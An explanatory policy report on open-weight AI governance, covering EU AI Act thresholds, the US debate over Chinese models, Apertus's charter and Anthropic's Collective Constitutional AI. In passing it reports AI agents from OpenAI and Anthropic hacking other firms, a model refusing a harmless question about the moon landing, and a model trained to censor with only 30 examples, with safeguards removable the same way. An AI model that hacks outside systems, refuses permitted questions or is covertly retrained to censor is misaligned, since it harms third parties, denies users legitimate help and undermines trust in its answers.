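For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a company then fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, about as much text as 750 novels.

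- original training: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- one third of that: 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations
- fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of 50,000. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the company would reach the threshold only by training on 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used.

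If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. The fine-tuning in the example used about 1/800 of the lower threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and those who become providers must document only their own changes.

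A high threshold makes sense because little would be gained by requiring every volunteer who quantizes a model to write a copyright policy. But the compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behavior has changed. Naseh and colleagues made a small model censor its answers about Taiwan with just 30 training examples. Someone could remove the safeguards from a powerful model with similarly little training and have no obligations to the AI Office as a provider.

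The Commission could still act in principle, because its test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Elected legislators passed the Act, but Commission officials chose the fraction after a month of public consultation, and they can change it.

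### Duties that still apply to the modifier

The company that fine-tuned the model may have other duties, because the Act also regulates AI systems, meaning finished products built on models. A company that builds a fine-tuned model into a product and sells it in the EU is the system's provider, and a business that uses the product is its deployer.

Suppose a startup fine-tunes Qwen to rank job applicants and sells the result to employers. The Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, so the startup will have to manage the system's risks and design it so that people can oversee it. Under Article 26, each employer will have to keep the system's logs, tell applicants that it is in use and assign someone competent to oversee it. Article 86 gives a rejected applicant the right to an explanation of the system's part in the decision. These rules apply whether or not the underlying model is open.

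Applicants will have to wait, however, because an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed many of the Act's high-risk rules, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The rules for uses such as hiring now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

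The dates for other duties did not change. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and deployers must label deepfakes. Mondaq describes the amendment's new bans on systems designed to produce intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on December 2, 2026. An open-source license doesn't exempt a system from any of these rules, but the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

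The amendment also changed who supervises AI systems. The AI Office alone now oversees a system whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National authorities remain responsible for most systems that companies build on another company's model. A single office can therefore supervise ChatGPT, while authorities in 27 countries share supervision of the many products that other companies build on Qwen or Llama.

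### The first months of enforcement

The Commission couldn't enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Shortly before these powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff.

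Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies in the first major case. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the AI Office began looking into them after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market.

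Neither company is in trouble for publishing weights, so the case won't show what the Commission can do about an open model. A test involving the best-known open models may be some way off, because providers of models on the European market before August 2, 2025, such as R1 and Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### Who wanted what in Washington

The American debate about Kimi K3 began while the model was still closed. Moonshot AI announced it on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). During those eleven days, only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have prevented the release. Three days before the weights came out, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) noted that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions that would cover open weights.

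American officials feared a serious cyberattack, the loss of the country's lead and a growing dependence on Chinese technology. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), they considered several measures short of a complete ban, including limits on government purchases and official security warnings. The Commerce Department had already looked at adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a license to use their technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against developers that had stolen intellectual property through distillation.

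Most of the industry opposed a ban, and the July letter was part of its lobbying. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an executive at the software company Replit welcomed the price pressure from Chinese models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "having more models is a good thing". OpenAI also had reason to worry about officials deciding which models a company could offer, because it had recently needed to work closely with the government before releasing one of its own.

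Anthropic's Dario Amodei considered a ban on open-weight models protectionist and ineffective. He wanted action against distillation, limits on chip exports to China, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objects that Anthropic's conditions would outlaw everything that makes open models good. Whether that is fair depends on the tests. If they required that a model be impossible to modify dangerously, every open model might fail, since no known protection withstands every kind of tampering.

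Outside the industry, Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that a ban would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that open models lack a "kill switch" but expects Chinese ones to spread through other countries whatever Washington does. He wants the government to commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety criteria. This funding would give a public body influence over a release before it happens, without a ban.

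### What a ban could reach

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, November 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. Closed models are much easier to stop, as an episode from that summer shows. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government had lifted the restriction by July 3.

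Users of a downloaded model would have kept their copies, so the officials who ordered the restriction unintentionally made a strong case for owning the weights. Governments and companies noticed, and one AI executive said in *Anthropic lifts export curbs as AI sovereignty fears grow* (Tarre, 2026) that the episode had shifted opinion toward open-source models.

Khawam argues that once a developer has published weights, export controls work only at certain chokepoints. The main ones are probably businesses that use the models, companies that host them, and government agencies that buy software. Airbnb, for example, says it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved service providers in the United States, so a government could order Airbnb or the providers to stop. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a ban could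 cover Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

A ban could not remove the copies people already have or close download sites in other countries. Tech Policy Press compares such a ban with gun control, which can improve safety even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison is reasonable for ordinary businesses, which won't risk prosecution to save money on AI. It is weaker for the attackers who worry officials most, since a skilled group needs only one copy and enough hardware to run it.

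American courts might also limit a ban. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and wants any licensing system to include free speech protections in case they are.

So far the government has done much less than it threatened. These were the main measures by November 20, 2026:

| Measure | Whom it would affect | Status |
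|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defense law | The Pentagon, which must exclude and remove AI from DeepSeek and certain other companies | Enacted |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies, and companies that sell them software built on Chinese models | Introduced in the House on October 1 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defense bill | The Pentagon, for models from ten Chinese companies and their derivatives | Proposed |
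| Disclosure rule | American companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion |
| Entity List or sanctions | Anyone in the United States who deals with the listed developers | Considered, not imposed |

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describe the enacted law, and Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the two bills. The disclosure rule is the newest idea. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), it would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, and officials hope the embarrassment will discourage companies from using them. Customers would learn that a model was Chinese, but not how the company had changed it or how well it worked.

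The Senate's bill would cover any model "substantially derived" from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. That would almost certainly include Perplexity's R1 1776, even though the company made it to undo Chinese censorship. Under the EU's rule, by contrast, Perplexity's retraining was almost certainly far too small to make the company the provider of a new model. The Senate's approach would be hard to enforce because uploaders often don't record which model they started from. Even the government has had trouble keeping track. Reuters found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

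### Release, hosting and private use

A government can keep a model out of circulation altogether only by acting before its release. For abilities such as helping to plan a biological attack, any later action may come too late to matter. But officials then have to judge the danger before the public has had much opportunity to test the model, and the developer may be in another country. European law can impose duties on a foreign developer that wants to supply the European market. If the developer clearly excludes the EU, the company that brings the model into a European product becomes its provider under the law, but Europeans can still download the weights from elsewhere.

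Governments have the most practical power over hosts and deployers. These businesses have addresses and income, they can change what users see within hours, and a regulator can return to them whenever new evidence appears. Rules can also vary by use, with a higher standard for a hospital than for a game. Governments have more of this power when models are large, because most people have to rent them from a host. That may change as smaller models improve. Hedlin points out that some open models already run on personal devices.

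Private use is the hardest to control, and governments have good reasons not to try very hard. To check which models people run at home, the police would have to inspect their computers, which is what Gladstein's dissident is trying to avoid. Governments can instead punish harmful acts, as the deepfake laws do, but usually only after someone has been hurt.

The best place to apply a rule therefore depends on the harm. If a hiring model treats older applicants unfairly, the employer can stop using it or correct the results, and it makes little difference that others have the weights. If a model can help an amateur break into a power company's network, rules for honest deployers won't do much to prevent that. American officials have mostly worried about the second kind of harm, yet the only restriction in the table that is already law controls what the Pentagon uses.

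### Who could still afford to publish

Defenders of open weights object that heavy legal duties would leave only the largest companies able to release models. The signers of the July letter warn against leaving critical technology, in Microsoft's (2026) words, "in the hands of a few providers". dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* says the disagreement is partly about whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the biggest laboratories. If the objection is right, a law meant to give the public more control could leave people with fewer developers to choose from and less ability to examine their models.

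In Europe, the threshold for systemic risk protects most small developers for now. Under the Commission's formula for converting compute into chip time, reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 5.6 million chip-hours on a widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, running at half its peak speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, the training alone costs about $11 million. A developer that can spend this much can probably pay for some safety testing. Below the threshold, the open-source exemption and the one-third rule leave universities and volunteers with few or no duties.

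This protection will weaken as chips and training methods improve, because a fixed threshold will cover cheaper and cheaper models unless the Commission raises it. The maximum fine also weighs more heavily on small developers. It is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with less than €500 million in turnover. For a developer with a turnover of €5 million, that is three years' turnover. The Commission can impose a smaller fine, but a cautious nonprofit might still decide not to publish.

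The duty to keep reducing risks after release could do the most damage to open developers. A closed developer can meet it by watching for misuse and closing accounts. If the Commission expected the same of open developers, none of them could comply, whatever their size, and the duty would amount to a ban that no legislature had passed. The code of practice avoids this by focusing on what a developer can do before release. Public bodies could lower the cost further by running the tests themselves, at no charge to small developers, though an evaluation unit of 36 people couldn't do that for many models.

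## Apertus and Anthropic's public constitution: openness and public input as separate choices

Public bodies can also influence an AI model before its release by building it themselves. Switzerland did this with Apertus, a language model that two of its public universities released in September 2025 with open weights, data and code. The Swiss team chose the model's values itself. Two years earlier, Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project had instead let the public help choose a model's values. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results, but did not release its weights.

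### Who paid for Apertus and who runs it

ETH Zurich and EPFL, both federal universities, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. The team published the weights, the training code, a series of checkpoints and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. It excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even from copies that others had collected earlier. A publisher who doubts this can run the scripts and look for its own articles, which it couldn't do with Llama or R1.

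The supercomputing center contributed more than 10 million GPU hours. The ETH Board, which supervises the two universities, and the telecom company Swisscom also funded the work, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*. The Board is giving the wider Swiss AI Initiative 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028. ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* reports that researchers from the two universities hold equal numbers of seats on the bodies that supervise and manage the institute behind the initiative. Other researchers can apply for computing time, but according to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, each team must include someone from the federal universities and institutes or, for small grants, from any Swiss academic institution.

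Swiss voters elect the parliament, the parliament elects the government, and the government appoints the ETH Board. Bovens looked for this kind of chain of delegation, and neither DeepSeek nor Meta has anything like it. But the chain mostly controls money and appointments. A voter who dislikes how Apertus answers a question about immigration is several steps away from anyone who could change the answer.

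### How the charter shapes the answers

The team wrote a set of principles, the Swiss AI Charter, to guide Apertus on controversial subjects. The charter draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. Its 11 articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses, cover topics such as preventing harm, respecting privacy and keeping humans in control.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues used the charter in four steps:

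1. They separated controversial prompts from ordinary ones. For the ordinary ones, they relied on an existing scoring model that another group had built from Llama 3.1, so the charter played no part.
2. They collected several answers to each controversial prompt. Ten came from an early version of Apertus, and other models wrote the rest.
3. They gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the full charter and had it rate each answer from 1 to 9. They then had it compare the five best answers in pairs.
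4. They trained Apertus to give more of the answers that ranked high and fewer of those that ranked low.

The rating in the third step is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen gives each one. If Qwen gives a 20 percent probability to a rating of 6, 50 percent to 7 and 30 percent to 8, the answer scores 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1. The training then compares that score with the scores of the ten answers from early Apertus. An answer that scores at least as high as eight of the ten gets a reward of 0.8.

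The team therefore relied on a Chinese company's model to interpret the Swiss charter, and other researchers have found that some Qwen models withhold facts about subjects that are sensitive in China. Nobody seems to have shown that this affected Apertus. The team checked Qwen's ratings by making good answers progressively worse and seeing whether the scores fell. But it used Qwen to make the answers worse, so the check can't establish that Qwen interprets "principled neutrality" the way a Swiss reader would. The team published its method and data, so a skeptic with enough computing power could repeat the training with a different judge and compare the results, which is a strong argument for full openness.

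### What Swiss residents were asked

The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through an online research platform and a university laboratory. It counted only the answers of the roughly 88 percent who passed an attention check. Each person read all 11 articles and rated how far chatbots should follow them, from "always" to "definitely not".

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3 percent. The rates they list for the 11 articles average 96.4 percent, though the difference hardly matters. Support was lowest, at 92.6 percent, for the article barring the AI from giving licensed professional advice. These figures leave out people who were neutral or unsure. With those people included, about 91 percent of responses were favorable.

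The survey is weak evidence for the team's conclusion that the charter captures shared Swiss values. Few people would object to an article about preventing harm or answering accurately, and the team could probably have found similar agreement outside Switzerland. Respondents also had to judge each article as a whole. Under Article 7, the AI should present information neutrally, which almost everyone wants, but also encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". A supporter of a radical reform might reasonably call that clause political, but respondents who liked the rest of the article could not reject the clause separately.

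Nor could respondents add a principle or choose between two drafts. They were commenting on a finished text that the survey described as hypothetical.

### Who can change the charter

Anyone can change how their own copy of Apertus behaves. The recommended system prompt includes a summary of the charter, and a deployer can rewrite or delete it. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI* mentions a version fine-tuned for in-house translation in Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton. These changes don't affect the official model or the charter, which the project still controls. The team planned to open the charter to other institutions and communities through "a democratized process", but didn't specify who would decide which suggestions to accept.

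In slides arguing that Switzerland needs its own models, Imanol Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, warns that "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". The warning was about foreign companies, but it applies to a team in Zurich and Lausanne too. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) also write, in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, that authority over the design of open models in general stays with the creators and other contributors, who determine a model's values through its training data, alignment and usage limits.

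Users do have some influence. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added a newer version, Apertus 1.5, to its assistant Lumo. This gives the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time, according to *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026). The team can learn from this feedback that people dislike an answer, but the team still decides whether to change it.

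### One thousand Americans write a constitution

Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a list of principles that it called a constitution. In its method, Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic then trains the chatbot on many such choices. Since the principles are in ordinary English, people with no technical knowledge can write them.

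*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the public wrote its own list. Five of the paper's seven authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match it on race because the survey company didn't track it. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

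The participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's statements. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, a third of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. Participants could add their own statements after voting on at least 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

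Moderators then removed duplicates, insults and off-topic statements, which left 275. They also removed demands that a constitution couldn't meet. One participant, for example, wanted the AI to report illegal activity, but a new principle would not give the model a way to do that. Excluding such demands was sensible for the experiment, but it meant that the public could discuss only how the chatbot answered, not what Anthropic did with the service.

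To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns and found two. They scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

score = p₁ × p₂

Suppose one group is nearly twice the size of the other, and 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 76 percent of all participants then agree, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. Because the cutoff is about 0.72, the statement is left out, which keeps the larger group from imposing its views on the smaller one.

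But this safeguard protects only groups that vote differently on many subjects. Suppose people with disabilities make up 14 percent of both groups, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else supports. The score is 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74, so the statement passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a fair description despite the safeguard. In this case the majority was considerate, and the final list included a principle about being accessible and flexible toward people with disabilities.

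The researchers chose the cutoff to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's list, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023).

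### What the public's principles changed

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and it tended to describe what the AI should do, whereas Anthropic's more often described what the AI should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, down to the random seeds. This makes the comparison unusually clean. The main results were:

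- **Ability.** The public's model scored 72.3 percent on a broad test of knowledge and Anthropic's scored 72.4 percent. The two were also about equal in mathematics.
- **Bias.** The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability.
- **Politics.** Neither model leaned toward one side more than the other did. The public's model resembled every political group slightly less, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.
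- **Manner.** When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real. Anthropic's model refused to answer.

Ordinary people can evidently write principles that produce a model as capable as Anthropic's own and, on one measure, fairer. This addresses a common worry that public input would make a model worse.

It is less clear how closely the model followed the principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows any particular principle. The participants couldn't check either, because Anthropic published the votes and both constitutions but not the weights. Someone who had voted for more objectivity could read the rule but not test the model trained on it. She could have tested Apertus, but she had no vote on its rules.

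The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. A user may ask for an answer that is both simple and complete, and 75 separate votes don't determine which matters more. Under the Swiss charter's article on such conflicts, the AI should explain the trade-off and avoid established harms before pursuing uncertain benefits. A small team can write a coherent text like this more easily than a thousand people voting on single sentences can.

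### Whether the results bound anyone

The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presented the exercise as a pilot. Anthropic had not promised to use the public's constitution in a product, and it continued to train its commercial models on its own constitution. According to the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic did add one principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution, the one about people with disabilities.

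That one principle reached millions of users, so the exercise had an effect. But Anthropic picked it from the list of 75 and didn't have to explain what happened to the other 74. Anthropic (2023) claims in a policy brief that the method increases representation, accountability and transparency. It did increase representation, since 1,002 people had a say they would not otherwise have had, and transparency, since anyone can read the votes. But it did not increase accountability by Bovens's test, because no forum could question the company afterwards or impose any consequence.

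OpenAI did something similar in August 2025. In *Collective alignment*, it reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who judged possible answers to questions about values. OpenAI compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. It changed the document to address some of the disagreements but not others. This went further than Anthropic's pilot because the results altered rules for models that people were using. OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

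The EPFL AI Center, one of the institutions behind Apertus, organized a more demanding exercise in November 2025. Its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four full days. The organizers wrote to 7,000 people whose addresses the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were available for all four days. The organizers drew the 40 from this group by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and political views.

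The members heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and lasting funding for AI research, including Apertus. None of the proposals concerned the charter.

The assembly had a built-in conflict of interest, since EPFL, an institution that develops Apertus, ran it and one of EPFL's professors briefed the members on open models and Swiss projects. The members didn't seem troubled by this, and rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. They had time to learn and argue, which participants in the Polis vote mostly lacked. But the report describes their proposals as a "working basis" for academic and political debate, and the Swiss government has no duty to respond to them.

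### The two projects side by side

| | Apertus | Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the principles? | The project team | Participants, with 21 starting statements from the researchers |
| Whom did it ask? | 163 Swiss residents | 1,002 American adults |
| What could they do? | Rate and rank the finished articles | Propose statements and vote on them |
| Who made the final selection? | The project team | The researchers, by a published voting formula |
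| Can outsiders test the trained model? | Yes, with its data and code | No |
| Can outsiders change their own copy? | Yes | No |
| Did the public's answers bind the developer? | No | No |

A developer could easily combine open weights with a public vote, because neither rules out the other. Apertus's developers could invite residents to rewrite its charter, and Anthropic could publish the weights of the model trained on the public's constitution. Either step would be an improvement, but the last row of the table would stay the same.

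To change that row, someone outside the project would need the authority to require changes. A developer could give a citizens' panel that authority by contract, or a legislature could do it by law. It would be enough to require the developer to either adopt the panel's decisions or defend a refusal before a body that could overrule it. Public control matters when the developer and the public disagree, and without such a requirement the developer can ignore the public in those cases.

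### BLOOM and the idea of an AI commons

One proposal for combining openness with control is to treat AI as a commons, a resource that the people who depend on it govern together. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for centuries without selling them or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, one of her best-known cases, a rule from 1517 bars villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. The villagers make such rules themselves, and an official can fine anyone who breaks them.

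*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies eight principles that Ostrom found in long-lasting commons to the data, models and computing power behind AI. Open weights are only the first requirement for this kind of governance. The principle most relevant to democratic control is collective choice, which means that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Other principles require clear membership, monitors who answer to the members, penalties that grow with the offense, and a quick, cheap way to settle disputes.

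The article cites BLOOM, built by the BigScience workshop, as an example of a model held in common. The workshop's volunteers trained the 176-billion-parameter model on a French public supercomputer and had far more say over it than Llama's users have ever had over Llama. The community also used BLOOM's license to forbid certain harmful uses, which means the model does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

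BLOOM only partly meets the standard of collective choice. Most participants were researchers with time to volunteer, and almost none of the millions of people who speak the model's languages helped make its rules. A commons also needs somebody to maintain it, and the workshop was temporary.

Open weights also fit awkwardly with the idea of membership. Ostrom distinguished a commons from an open-access resource, which anyone can use without following any rules. Downloadable weights are closer to open access. Open access does less damage to a model than it would to a pasture, because copying a model leaves just as much for everyone else. The scarce resources are the computing power and the work of documenting, correcting and hosting the model, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that these need rules about who contributes. A community could govern these resources, and through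 them the official version of the model, but it would have little power over a stranger's modified copy.

To become a commons in this sense, Apertus would have to define who its members are and let them amend the charter. It would also need ways to hear complaints and make the team comply. The team has already done the hardest part of monitoring by publishing nearly everything.

### Public AI

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) starts from the cost of using a model. It compares open models to a library that has grown so large that readers can't find a book without hiring a private guide. The books are free, but in practice readers depend on the guides, much as most people depend on whoever hosts an open model.

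Their alternative, public AI, has four parts:

- **Public support.** Governments pay for running, adapting and improving models, as well as for the first training.
- **Public access.** Researchers, local communities and poorer countries get the means to build and use models that can compete with commercial ones.
- **Public governance.** Institutions accountable to the public, such as governments, national laboratories, universities and nonprofits, host and maintain the models.
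- **Private commitments.** Companies make promises about openness, safety and community control, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

Switzerland has made progress on the first two. *Apertus 1.5* (Rietz-Pankoke, Russo and Anchisi) reports that the supercomputing center now runs the model for Swiss academics. A separate initiative, the Public AI Inference Utility (2025), launched in the same month as the first version of Apertus to give people elsewhere access.

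The third part of the proposal needs to be more specific. Universities host and maintain Apertus, so it appears to satisfy the definition, yet its team could write the charter without giving the public a vote. Tan and colleagues reply to defenders of commercial AI that "Access is not governance", but public ownership isn't enough for public governance either. A public institution would also need a procedure that lets residents contest and change its decisions about the model.

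Critics of public AI expect public projects to be slow, wasteful and easy for special interests to capture. Tan and colleagues accept that these risks are real, but cite successes such as GPS, the internet and the physics laboratory CERN. They also consider the argument that governments should regulate AI companies and leave building AI to them. They agree that regulation is essential, but point out that forbidding harmful conduct doesn't guarantee that anyone will provide a useful service.

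Whether public AI can give people much control also depends on how many of them use it. In May 2025, one of Meta's small Llama models had about 6 million downloads a month, while a comparable, fully open model from Ai2 had 29,000. Apertus has done better than the Ai2 model. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its competitiveness. If most Swiss residents keep using ChatGPT, even a perfectly democratic charter for Apertus will affect few of the answers they read.

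### Himmelreich's case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that any of this extra participation is a good idea. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he objects to proposals to involve more people in more decisions about how AI is designed and used. He argues that existing legislatures, courts and regulators can govern AI as they govern other technologies, and that new forums would duplicate them. Participation also takes time and money, which people have in unequal amounts, so it can give more power to those who already have plenty. Participants may also overlook moral problems that affect people who don't take part.

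The Swiss assembly partly supports the worry about fairness. Only 177 of the 7,000 people invited, or 2.5 percent, were willing and able to attend. University graduates made up 49 percent of these volunteers, compared with 44 percent of everyone who answered the questionnaire. The weighted lottery reduced graduates' share of the assembly to 37.5 percent, so organizers can correct much of the imbalance if they plan for it. An open call for comments on the charter would lack this correction and would probably attract mainly academics and activists.

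Himmelreich is also right that democratic control doesn't require public participation in design. Ofcom got X to fix its age checks without consulting a citizens' panel, and Parliament banned intimate deepfakes through an ordinary law. For most AI products, better-funded regulators would do more for the public than another survey of people's values.

His objection is weaker where existing institutions have left a decision to a small group. No Swiss law determines how a publicly funded chatbot should discuss immigration or neutrality, and most people wouldn't want a minister to write its answers, so the team made those choices itself. Parliament isn't making them, so a panel chosen by lot would not duplicate its work. Parliament could keep the final say by creating the panel, defining its powers and hearing any dispute between the panel and the universities.

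Paying forty people to meet for four days would cost 48,000 francs, before staff and travel, assuming 300 francs per person per day. That is only about a quarter of 1 percent of the ETH Board's grant to the initiative, and the payment would let people attend who can't afford to give up four days unpaid. Doing the same for each of the millions of models on Hugging Face would be absurd, but few of those are publicly funded or presented as representing a country's values.
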